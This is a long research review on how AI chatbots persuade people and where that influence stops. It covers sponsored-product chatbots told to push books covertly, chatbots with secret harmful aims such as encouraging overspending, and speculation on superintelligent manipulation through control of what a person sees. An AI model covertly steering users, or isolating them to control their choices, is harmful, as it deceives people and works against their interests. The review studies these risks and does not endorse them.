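Experiments suggest that telling people they are talking to an AI often does little to reduce its influence on them. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study by Esther Boissin and colleagues in which 955 people each named a belief that most experts would reject. GPT-4o then argued against it over two rounds. The researchers told some people that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert", which many took to mean a human. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 points out of 100, and belief in other unsupported ideas by about 6, whichever they had been told.

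Neither description gave people a reason to distrust their partner, so the study doesn't show what a real warning would do. But *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites two other studies in which labeling messages as AI-generated or possibly biased did not reliably reduce their influence. The openly persuasive chatbot that Velez and colleagues tested was also far more effective than the covert one.

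*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested a more specific warning in a shopping experiment. In it, 2,012 regular e-book readers were asked to choose a book from a catalog of about 5,500. A computer randomly designated one in five of the displayed books as sponsored, so someone who ignored all promotion would have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some people used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading AI models.

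| How the books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to push sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to push them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

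To calculate the detection score, the researchers asked people afterward whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, toward which books. A person's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. Most low scores came from people who noticed no bias. Of those who talked to the pushy chatbot without a warning, only 22% reported any bias, but those who did usually named sponsored books.

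The warning told people that the chatbot would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label then appeared beside each sponsored book. The chatbot no longer had to hide the sponsorship, but it still had instructions to push those books strongly. The share of people who chose a sponsored book fell by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 4, so the warning may have protected some people. The researchers also ran the version with the warning about two weeks after the version without it, which makes the comparison less reliable.

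The labels may have done so little partly because a "Sponsored" label on one book doesn't reveal that the chatbot is underselling the other four. The chatbot was much more likely to attach caveats to unsponsored books and often gave them only flat, brief descriptions, while it wrote about 67 more words on average about each sponsored book. Conversations with more of these caveats and flat descriptions were more likely to end with a sponsored choice, though the analysis is correlational. The chatbot also occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

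In the persuasion knowledge model's terms, a label gives people knowledge of the persuader and its aims but not of its tactics. Fan and colleagues tried teaching something closer to tactics. They randomly assigned 274 people to watch a video on the history of AI or play through a tutorial as a language model in training. The tutorial included examples of manipulation and showed how models use emotional appeals and personal details. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to extract money for no stated reason, or recommended a hotel.

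The tutorial reduced the odds that the chatbot would succeed by 42%. If half of people would have given in without the tutorial, about 37% would give in with it. The result was barely statistically significant, and the true effect could be close to zero. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, so the tutorial probably didn't work just by making people suspicious of AI in general. Comparing the tutorial directly with a label would better test whether knowing the tactics helps more than knowing the source.

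When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot in the shopping experiment to avoid being noticed, it toned down its tactics. People detected the persuasion much less often, but the chatbot's success rate fell from 61% to 41%, which is still about twice the rate of random choice.

At the end, people could keep their book or take $1 instead. Once they had chosen, the researchers revealed the whole scheme, named the sponsored books and let them choose again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups that had used a pushy chatbot, compared with about 1 point among users of the search page. Fewer than 40% had initially kept their book, so the number of keepers fell by roughly one in seven. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the warning and labels, so they apparently learned something new from the full explanation. This fits Friestad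 and Wright's idea that people reinterpret a persuader's earlier behavior once they recognize the tactic, although most people who had kept their book still kept it.

The low stakes limit what we can learn about resistance from the experiment. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet in every group more than 60% of people preferred a dollar to a book. Someone choosing between unfamiliar novels has little reason to defend their first preference, and a single session gives them little time to learn the persuader's habits. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. The neutral chatbot could read people's requests too, so the jump from 27% to 61% came from the instruction to persuade.

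### The person as a second controller

People react to persuaders, but they also try to control things themselves. The engineer William Powers built a theory of behavior on this idea, which became known as perceptual control theory. In his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*, he argued that people have target values for what they perceive, such as how warm they feel or how fairly others treat them, and act to keep their perceptions close to those targets. According to the theory, much of what looks like a response to an input is the correction of a disturbance.

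Powers demonstrated the idea with two rubber bands knotted together. A volunteer holds one end and tries to keep the knot above a dot on the table, while the experimenter moves the other end. When the experimenter pulls one way, the volunteer pulls the other way to keep the knot in place. The experimenter can therefore steer the volunteer's hand almost anywhere, but can't steer the knot.

A persuader can exploit the same arrangement. Suppose a customer wants to feel generous, and a salesperson hints that the gift they have picked looks a little cheap. The customer buys a more expensive one. The salesperson has disturbed the customer's sense of being generous, which changes what the customer does without changing what the customer wants. The tactic stops working if the customer also sets a firm budget, just as the volunteer's hand would stop following if the volunteer decided to keep it still.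 Much of the evidence for Powers's theory comes from simple tracking tasks like the one with the rubber bands, so applying it to opinions and purchases is more speculative.

When two controllers want different values of the same thing, they come into conflict. Imagine two people sharing a shower. One works the hot tap and wants 40°C, and the other works the cold tap and wants 36°C. On each turn, the first corrects a fraction *p* of the error they feel and the second corrects a fraction *q* of theirs, so the temperature *y* changes as follows:

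*y*(next) = *y* + *p*(40 − *y*) + *q*(36 − *y*).

The water temperature settles at the weighted average (40*p* + 36*q*)/(*p* + *q*). If *p* and *q* are both 0.25, that is 38°C, which satisfies neither person. On every turn, one opens the hot tap enough to add half a degree and the other opens the cold tap enough to remove it, so the water stays at 38°C while both taps open further. When one tap can open no more, the person at the other tap gets the temperature they want.

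A conversation can reach the same kind of standoff. The salesperson adds offers, the customer adds objections, and the customer keeps saying "maybe". Anyone who measured only the customer's opinion would wrongly conclude that the offers had no effect, because the customer was working to cancel them. The result depends on who runs out of arguments, patience or time first.

Two controllers can also be unstable together when each would be stable alone. The shared shower settles only if *p* + *q* is less than 2. If both people correct 1.2 times their error, either could settle the water alone, because 1.2 is below that limit. Together they multiply the water's difference from 38°C by −1.4 each turn, so water at 37°C goes to 39.4°C, then 36.0°C, then 40.7°C. A persuader who tuned their approach on passive listeners might therefore find it far too forceful with someone who pushes back.

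Robotics researchers have measured how influence changes when people adapt over repeated encounters. Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, tested a simulated self-driving car designed to slow down the human driver next to it. The car calculated how a driver who wanted to go fast without crashing would respond to each possible maneuver, then chose the one that would slow that driver most. Forty-five people chose their responses online, and 10 drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Each met the car 36 times, on highways and at intersections and roundabouts.

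The car's influence faded. In the last encounter, the online participants passed it significantly more often than in the first, and those with steering wheels got significantly further down the road. The researchers had made the steering-wheel group practice on empty roads until they reached expert scores, so better driving skills probably don't explain the whole change. The car treated people as if they would always respond in the same way, but they learned what it was likely to do and worked around it.

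Sagheb and colleagues then tried making a robot harder to predict. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room while a drone tried to cross their path first. One version of the drone always gave way when the person came within a fixed distance. The other switched at random between giving way early and giving way late. Over 25 encounters with each version, the unpredictable drone spent significantly less time backing away. People seemed to insist on going first more often as they got used to the predictable drone, but that trend was not statistically significant. The experiment is better evidence that unpredictability increased the drone's influence than that it kept that influence from fading.

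Another remedy is to model the adaptation itself. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) designed robots that estimate how their present behavior will change the person's future strategy. For example, a car that keeps cutting in may teach a human driver to speed up and block it. The robots were tested with 11 people in a drone experiment and 20 in a driving simulator. Over more than 25 encounters, they kept their influence better than earlier designs did. Random switching also helps and requires almost no knowledge of the person, whereas this method requires the robot to learn how the person adapts.

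### Steering a learner with hidden goals

Game theory gives a precise answer to one version of the problem, in which a persuader tries to steer someone who learns from experience and whose goals the persuader doesn't know. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) studies two players, an optimizer and a learner, who play the same game many times. Each knows only their own payoffs. The learner's regret is how much more they would have earned by repeating the best single choice in every round. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks toward zero as the game goes on, whatever the optimizer does.

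The optimizer wants to earn the Stackelberg value, the most they could get per round by committing to one strategy, possibly a randomized one, and letting the learner respond in their own best interest. Earlier work showed that an optimizer who knows the learner's payoffs can get arbitrarily close to this value under mild conditions. Zhang and colleagues proved that without that knowledge, no method can do this against every no-regret learner.

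Their proof uses two small games, which can describe a salesperson and a regular customer. On each visit, the salesperson is either generous or pushy, and the customer either accepts or declines. They choose at the same time, so the customer has to rely on the salesperson's record. The customer is either a skeptic or a bargain hunter, and the salesperson doesn't know which. Each cell gives the payoff if the customer accepts, then the payoff if the customer declines.

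| Approach | Salesperson | Skeptic | Bargain hunter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.1 | 1 / 0 |
| Pushy | 1 / 0.1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |

The skeptic always does better by declining, so the salesperson should always be pushy and earn 0.1 per visit. The bargain hunter should accept if the salesperson is generous more than half the time. The salesperson does best against this customer by being generous on slightly more than half of the visits and pushy on the rest, which earns almost 0.5 per visit.

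Now suppose the customer declines every time. A salesperson whose method works on skeptics will end up pushy on nearly every visit. But declining is also the bargain hunter's best response to a pushy salesperson, so a bargain hunter can behave exactly like a skeptic without regret. Over 1,000 visits, the salesperson earns about 100 from a customer who could have brought in almost 500, and cannot detect the mistake from the replies.

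A few generous visits won't expose the bargain hunter, who loses little by ignoring them. If the salesperson is generous so often that declining would lead to large losses, the bargain hunter can switch to an ordinary learning rule and still avoid lasting regret. But a salesperson who was generous that often would have lost too much against a real skeptic. This is a worst-case result, because the learner in the proof is designed to defeat a particular optimizer. It shows that such a customer could exist, not that customers usually behave this way. The salesperson's only difficulty is finding out what the customer wants, since a salesperson who knew which type they faced could steer either one.

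The optimizer can steer the learner again if it knows something about how the learner learns. In one case Zhang and colleagues analyze, each player has two options, and after every round the learner shifts toward the option that would have paid more against the optimizer's last move. The optimizer can therefore tell from the direction of the shift which option the learner prefers. The salesperson can be generous half the time, see whether the customer becomes more or less inclined to accept, then try a quarter or three quarters of the time depending on the result, and so on. Each test halves the range that contains the customer's tipping point, so seven tests locate it to within 1%.

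The salesperson then settles on being generous slightly more often than the tipping point. If the tipping point is 50%, for instance, being generous 52% of the time earns 0.48 per visit once the customer accepts consistently. A wider margin gives up more profit on every visit, but a narrower one gives the customer less reason to accept, so the customer refuses more often before accepting consistently.

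Zhang and colleagues solve one other case, in which the learner has more options and its responses are noisy. Here the optimizer must know the exact form of the learner's updating rule, including the step sizes, and repeat each test often enough to average out the noise.

In the two-option case, the optimizer needs only a crude model in which the learner moves toward whichever option would have given it a higher payoff. But the optimizer also sees the learner's probability of choosing each option, whereas a real salesperson usually sees only a yes or a no. The learner must also keep following the rule during the tests. Zhang and colleagues point out that a learner might accept a limited amount of regret to keep the optimizer from discovering its payoffs, like a customer who passes up a good early offer to avoid looking eager.

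Paying people is another way to learn what they want. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) describes a mediator that doesn't know the players' payoffs but knows the structure of the game and sees how each round ends. The mediator first uses payments in test rounds to learn what the players value, then uses recommendations and further payments to steer them toward an outcome in which each player does best by following the advice. The players can tell test rounds from steering rounds, so the method doesn't depend on them not noticing.

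## Does a persuader need to forecast the person, and would greater ability change that?

The most thorough way to persuade someone is to find out what they know and want, predict how they would react to each possible message, and send the one that would work best. Psychologists call the ability to reason about other people's beliefs and desires theory of mind. Planning theory of mind is the use of that ability to change what someone does, and it requires forecasting that person's reaction to each message considered. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* describes three experiments that tested whether persuaders need it. The persuaders were people and OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025.

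### A target that punishes guessing

Each game involved three proposals, such as policies on AI, and each proposal affected three things, such as public trust or the speed of development. The persuader knew all nine effects and wanted the target to choose proposal A. The target did not know four of them and initially preferred proposal C. Learning two of those four would lead the target to choose A, but also learning either of the other two would prevent this. A persuader who disclosed everything would lose, because a fully informed target would choose B.

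In the first experiment, the target was a bot with fixed values that always chose the best proposal according to the facts it had. Only facts could sway it. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information. In "revealed" games the persuader could see what the bot knew and valued, while in "hidden" games the persuader had to ask.

Trial and error works badly on this bot because a persuader can't take back a fact. Someone who disclosed facts at random would win at most 7.5% of the time. Asking what the bot knows narrows the choice to the four facts it doesn't know, and a persuader who picks two of those at random would win one time in six. To pick the right two reliably, the persuader also has to ask what the bot values and then calculate how it would respond.

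In the hidden games, o3 succeeded 6% of the time, no better than guessing, while people succeeded 29% of the time. In the revealed games, o3 succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 22% for people. So o3 could calculate which facts to disclose, but didn't collect the information it needed. In the hidden games it disclosed 5.3 facts on average, although only two could help, while people disclosed 2.5. People also asked more about what the bot knew and valued.

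The human results come from an earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025). The older model o1-preview showed the same weakness in that study, winning 78% of the revealed games but doing no better than chance in the hidden ones. Some of the 124 human persuaders never persuaded the bot, and others won every game they played.

### Persuading people without a plan

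In the second experiment, people replaced the bot. The researchers gave them the bot's values and partial information, and paid them a bonus for choosing the proposal that was best by those values. In the third experiment, people followed their own preferences, which the researchers estimated from a survey.

| Target | o3, hidden | People, hidden | o3, revealed | People, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
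| Rational bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own preferences | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

With human targets, o3 no longer trailed the human persuaders in the hidden games. It led them by 17 and 6 points in those games, but neither lead was statistically significant. Its leads in the revealed games were statistically significant.

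It is less clear how much persuasion took place. The researchers compared these results with the 7.5% that a guesser could achieve against the bot, but a person who chose again at random would pick the persuader's proposal a third of the time. People who had already chosen the best proposal would probably have stuck with it if left alone, so the rate without persuasion is probably below a third, but nobody measured it. Random choice is unlikely to explain o3's 51%, but it could explain its 43%, which comes from only 23 games.

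To find out how the persuaders succeeded, the researchers calculated what the bot would have chosen after hearing the same facts. In the hidden games of the second experiment, it would have chosen the persuader's proposal only 2% of the time, whether the persuader was o3 or a person. Judged by their assigned values, the human targets' choices were almost never worse than the bot's and sometimes better. But when two proposals looked equally good, the bot kept its first preference, whereas a person could choose the persuader's proposal as a favor without losing anything.

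It is unclear whether o3 used feedback or relied on arguments that work on most people. It asked its human targets few questions, averaging 0.4 per hidden game in the second experiment and 0.6 in the third. It could still have used information they volunteered. But if it had used their replies to choose the right facts, the same facts should have convinced the bot more often. It may have adjusted its framing instead. In one conversation, o3 seems to have tried to change what the target valued by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems.

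The researchers think o3 mostly relied on general-purpose arguments and a large volume of information. This is plausible and fits earlier evidence that AI persuades by making many factual claims. Settling the question would require a yoked design, in which a second person receives the same messages. Either way, o3 could influence people without the planning the bot required.

Knowing the person still seems to have helped. With targets who followed their own preferences, o3's success rose from 43% in the hidden games to 94% in the revealed ones. But this comparison rests on 41 games, and the difference is not statistically significant when excluded games are included. The researchers had kept a game only if the target's first choice matched the one they expected from the survey, which happened in 39% of the completed games, compared with about a third expected from guessing. Confusion about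 the task was part of the problem, since even people with assigned values chose correctly only half the time. Still, keeping only the games in which the survey was right probably exaggerates how useful such a survey would be to a persuader facing an ordinary person.

### Cold reading

Fortune-tellers have long combined statements that suit almost anyone with close attention to the client's reactions, a practice called cold reading. The psychologist Ray Hyman described it in a 1977 article about how to convince strangers that you know all about them. The cold reader notes the client's clothing and manner, makes general remarks about common problems, and watches the client's eyes and body. If a remark about money gets no reaction, the cold reader might try one about family, and say more once the client shows interest. This requires a crude model of what worries people and close observation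 of the client, but no forecast of what the client will say.

Hyman read palms as a teenager and came to believe in palmistry because his clients were so impressed. Then Stanley Jaks, a professional mentalist, suggested telling clients the opposite of what their palms indicated. Hyman tried this with a few clients, and the readings were just as successful. The detailed theory of the client that he believed he was relying on had added nothing to the readings' success.

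The reactions may not have added much either. In a study published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students what each thought was a personal analysis based on a test they had taken. They all received the same text, and on average they rated its accuracy at 4.3 out of 5. Forer got these ratings in open loop, without using the students' reactions to adjust the text. Feedback would let someone giving a reading add details that a fixed text can't contain, but neither Hyman's anecdote nor Forer's study measures how much that helps.

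Cold readers also have an easier task than most persuaders. The client usually wants the reading to make sense, and fills in the details that connect a vague remark to their own life. Getting people to make a decision they would otherwise reject is much harder than convincing them that they have been understood.

### Does a profile help?

A persuader with a detailed profile of someone should be able to forecast them better. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such a profile helps by having ten language models try to persuade simulated people. Another model played each person, following a written profile covering traits such as personality and speaking style. In debates on controversial topics, showing the persuader the full profile raised its persuasion score by 18% on average, or about 0.9 points on a nine-point scale. The researchers also told persuaders with a profile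 to plan ahead, but that instruction probably doesn't explain the gain, because profiles with wrong information did little to raise the score.

The gain may not carry over to real people, because the simulated person followed the profile as a script, while any profile of a real customer leaves out most of what matters to them. Han and colleagues checked their simulations against five volunteers in 50 conversations. The persuader scored about as well against the volunteers as against simulations based on their profiles, and the two sets of scores were moderately correlated. In another check, a model simulated the final replies of people in real online debates, some of whom had changed their minds. Comparing the simulated replies from one debate of each kind correctly picked out the person who had changed their mind about 67% of the time with a profile and 61% without, where guessing would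 give 50%.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested profiles on real people. Its 1,035 participants asked GPT-4o for everyday advice on matters such as money, health or relationships. In most groups the chatbot secretly pursued an aim, either harmful, such as encouraging overwork or needless spending, or beneficial, such as encouraging rest or cheaper options. Some of these chatbots also received the person's answers to a questionnaire about their background, values and personality, and were told to use them.

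| Secret aim | Shift toward the aim without a profile | With a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.7 points | 10.4 points |
| Beneficial | −2.8 points | −0.4 points |

The scale runs from 0 to 100. Profiles made no significant difference, but the harmful aims moved people much further than the beneficial ones. Shen and colleagues suggest that many people already agreed with the beneficial aims, which left less room for change.

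Earlier experiments also found little benefit from personal information, perhaps because the persuader could learn much the same from the replies. That explanation is weaker here, since the chatbots without a profile had instructions to keep their answers generic and not to use what they knew about the user. They complied only in part. In a small sample of conversations, human raters scored their personalization at 2.0 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the chatbots with a profile. A profile could also have only a limited effect on the choice of tactic, because the system offered the chatbot just three randomly drawn tactics at each turn.

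Shen and colleagues then had four language models predict each person's final rating from the initial rating and the complete conversation. GPT-4o did best, but its predictions were still off by an average of 14.3 points. Predicting no change for everyone would have been barely worse, with an average error of 15.7 points, because ratings moved by that much on average in either direction. Adding the person's profile made almost no difference to GPT-4o's accuracy. The chatbots with harmful aims moved the average belief by about 10 points, even though none of the tested models could forecast an individual's response well. All four are older models, and a newer one might do better.

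Using a wrong profile of the reader can be worse than using no profile. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that donation appeals tailored to the reader raised more than generic appeals in one study but not in the other. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. A persuader in a conversation might notice the mismatch and correct it, which the writer of an appeal cannot do.

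### From an average shift to one particular person

Moving a group's average is much easier than controlling a particular person. Shen and colleagues found that people whose chatbot had a secret aim moved an average of 5.8 points toward it, compared with 1.4 points for people in the other groups. But the standard deviation was 22 points in both cases. If one person were picked at random from each set of groups, the person whose chatbot had a secret aim would have moved further toward it only about 55% of the time. A small average shift might win a close election, but it would be little use to someone who needed to persuade a particular judge.

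Repeated attempts could make influence more reliable. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p* = 0.5, five attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. The persuader only needs to be able to see that an attempt has failed and try again, which doesn't require a forecast.

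However, the result depends on why the attempts fail. Suppose half of all people give in at the first attempt and the other half never do. The success rate after one attempt is still 50%, but further attempts can't raise it. The middle column of the table shows a case in between, where each person has their own fixed chance of giving in at each attempt, and these chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

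| Attempts | Everyone has a 50% chance each time | Each person has a different chance | Half give in at once, half never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 50% |
| 5 | 97% | 83% | 50% |
| 20 | more than 99.9% | 95% | 50% |

An experiment with one attempt per person can't distinguish these cases, because the first row is the same in all of them. The best AI persuaders won over about half of the people who initially opposed them, but that doesn't show how many of the rest a second attempt would persuade. The evidence from repeated messages suggests that people who resist one attempt often resist later ones too. When GPT-5 tried to change people's beliefs message by message, many barely moved, and the Italians who had four weekly conversations stayed close to their initial opinions.

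Attempts can also affect one another. A clumsy attempt may put the person on guard, and a persuader who learns from each failure could do better than the table suggests.

Leading someone through a series of decisions is harder still. If a plan has ten steps, each step succeeds 90% of the time, and one failure ends the attempt, the plan succeeds only 35% of the time. If the persuader can notice a failure and retry the failed step once with the same chance of success, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the plan succeeds 90% of the time. Feedback is especially useful in a long plan, where small chances of failure would otherwise add up, provided that failures are reversible and the second attempt has a real chance of success.

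### Would a superintelligence need forecasts?

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos limits how well a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could manipulate people. Some people who write about AI expect that it could do so almost at will. Heninger and Johnson assume that the superintelligence has unlimited cognitive ability and computing power but must still obey the laws of physics.

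Errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system, so better measurements extend a forecast only a little. If the error doubles every hour, for example, an instrument a thousand times more accurate adds only about ten hours. Individual neurons and small neural networks in the brain can behave chaotically, so some important aspects of human behavior may be unpredictable even to a superintelligence. If it can't predict how someone will respond, it will find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over them.

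Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that generalizing from neurons to people is uncertain, because nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic. They also point out that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact course isn't. Forecasters can't usefully predict the weather more than about ten days ahead, but they still know that summer will be warmer than winter. A persuader's crude model also describes general tendencies, so much of it may hold despite chaos.

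Readers of the post objected that intelligence doesn't have to work through prediction. One commenter pointed out that people cope with the weather partly by finding ways to handle whatever comes. Similarly, a skilled pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it, although nobody can predict its path for long. A reply suggested that limits on prediction would then matter more for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, than for an AI that acts.

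One commenter argued that chaos makes a system easier to steer, because a tiny push can have a large effect. Another replied that no agent can control a system beyond its ability to predict it. The method of controlling chaos described earlier supports a position between these, because it requires forecasting only the next step.

That method works only while the controller stays in contact, so the case for limits is stronger here. One commenter thought that if a person's mind were chaotic enough to need constant correction, a retreat in the countryside would clear it of an AI's influence. Opinion changes fade in experiments, which suggests that a break could help, though apparently because people drift back toward their old opinions rather than because of chaos. The commenter also argued that a target with a tighter feedback loop could cancel an outside influence even if the target were much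 less intelligent than the influencer. For instance, a customer who checks their bank balance every evening can undo a salesperson's influence without understanding how the salesperson persuaded them.

Another reader found the whole argument unconvincing because people are so easy to manipulate that even ordinary manipulators do it all the time. This supports the idea that influence doesn't require superhuman forecasting. But it isn't evidence that a more capable manipulator would have reliable control, because a manipulator who often succeeds with someone or other may still be unable to steer a particular person to a particular decision.

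Heninger and Johnson's argument also links prediction and control too closely. A salesperson can predict what a customer who refuses every offer will do, but can't sell them anything. A customer whose mood changes from hour to hour is hard to predict, yet may be easy to sell to if the salesperson can wait for a good moment. Unpredictability is a serious obstacle mainly for a persuader who, like Wiener's gunner, cannot correct a mistake.

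### Which limits could greater ability loosen?

A more capable persuader could read people better. In *Sensed but Not Told*, attitudes moved toward the chatbot in 53% of conversations when it received data on heart rate and pupil size, compared with 26% when it didn't. The study was small, and the data always came with an instruction to infer the person's emotional state and adapt to it, so the effects of the two can't be separated. The researchers also didn't check whether the chatbot's inferences were correct. Still, the result suggests that people may reveal more than a persuader normally picks up from their words.

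Asking better questions would help too. When o3 lost to the rational bot, it lacked information that the bot would have given if asked, and it did well once it had that information. A model that learned to ask before arguing could close much of the gap between 6% and 65% without getting better at calculating how the bot would respond. The benefit would be smaller with people, since they can refuse to answer or may not know what would change their minds.

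A better general model of people could make a persuader more successful with everyone, including strangers. It might contain stronger arguments, or more accurate knowledge of how long people need to think before they decide. AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger and Johnson's post, notes on its wiki that finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic system can itself be difficult. Great ability could therefore still help where detailed forecasts are impossible.

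The persuader may also be free to choose the target. Suppose each person has a 5% chance of agreeing to a harmful request. A persuader who needs one particular person to agree will usually fail, but one who can ask 20 people has a 64% chance that at least one will agree, and with 100 people the chance is over 99%. The persuader needs no insight into any of them, though being able to recognize the most susceptible people would reduce the number to ask. An AI that talks to millions of people has a large advantage here, but the advantage disappears if only one person can approve the request.

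### Which limits belong to the person or the situation?

Having only one opportunity can limit even an ideal persuader. Suppose a customer will agree to a purchase on a good day and refuse on a bad one. Half of all days are good, and a phone call on the morning of the meeting decides which kind of day it is. If the persuader has to fix the date a week ahead, even a perfect pitch succeeds only half the time, because the information needed to choose a better date doesn't exist yet. A chance to ask again on a second day raises the success rate to 75%, which no increase in skill could do in this case.

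Other limits are practical. A customer who can't afford the car won't buy it however much they want it, and a required waiting period gives them time to cool off or ask a friend. An intelligent persuader can also fail because the person's goals are hidden. The theorem by Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar on steering learners holds regardless of computing power, as long as its conditions are met.

When persuasion has little effect, it is often hard to tell whether the person was unpersuadable or the persuader wasn't good enough. The participants who barely changed their views when GPT-5 argued with them had read only a few short messages from one model. Some might never have changed their minds, while others might have responded to an argument that GPT-5 didn't try. An experiment with one persuader can't rule out that a better one would succeed.

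A persuader who gains power over the situation can also change the limits it imposes. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post imagined a malicious genius in sole charge of a ward of people with intellectual disabilities. The genius could shape the residents' behavior however they tried to resist. Much of that control would come from deciding whom the residents could see and whether they could leave. An AI system that chose what someone read, whom they heard from and when they had to decide could likewise create opportunities to persuade them and remove competing influences. It might then control the person more reliably even if it forecast their replies no better than before.
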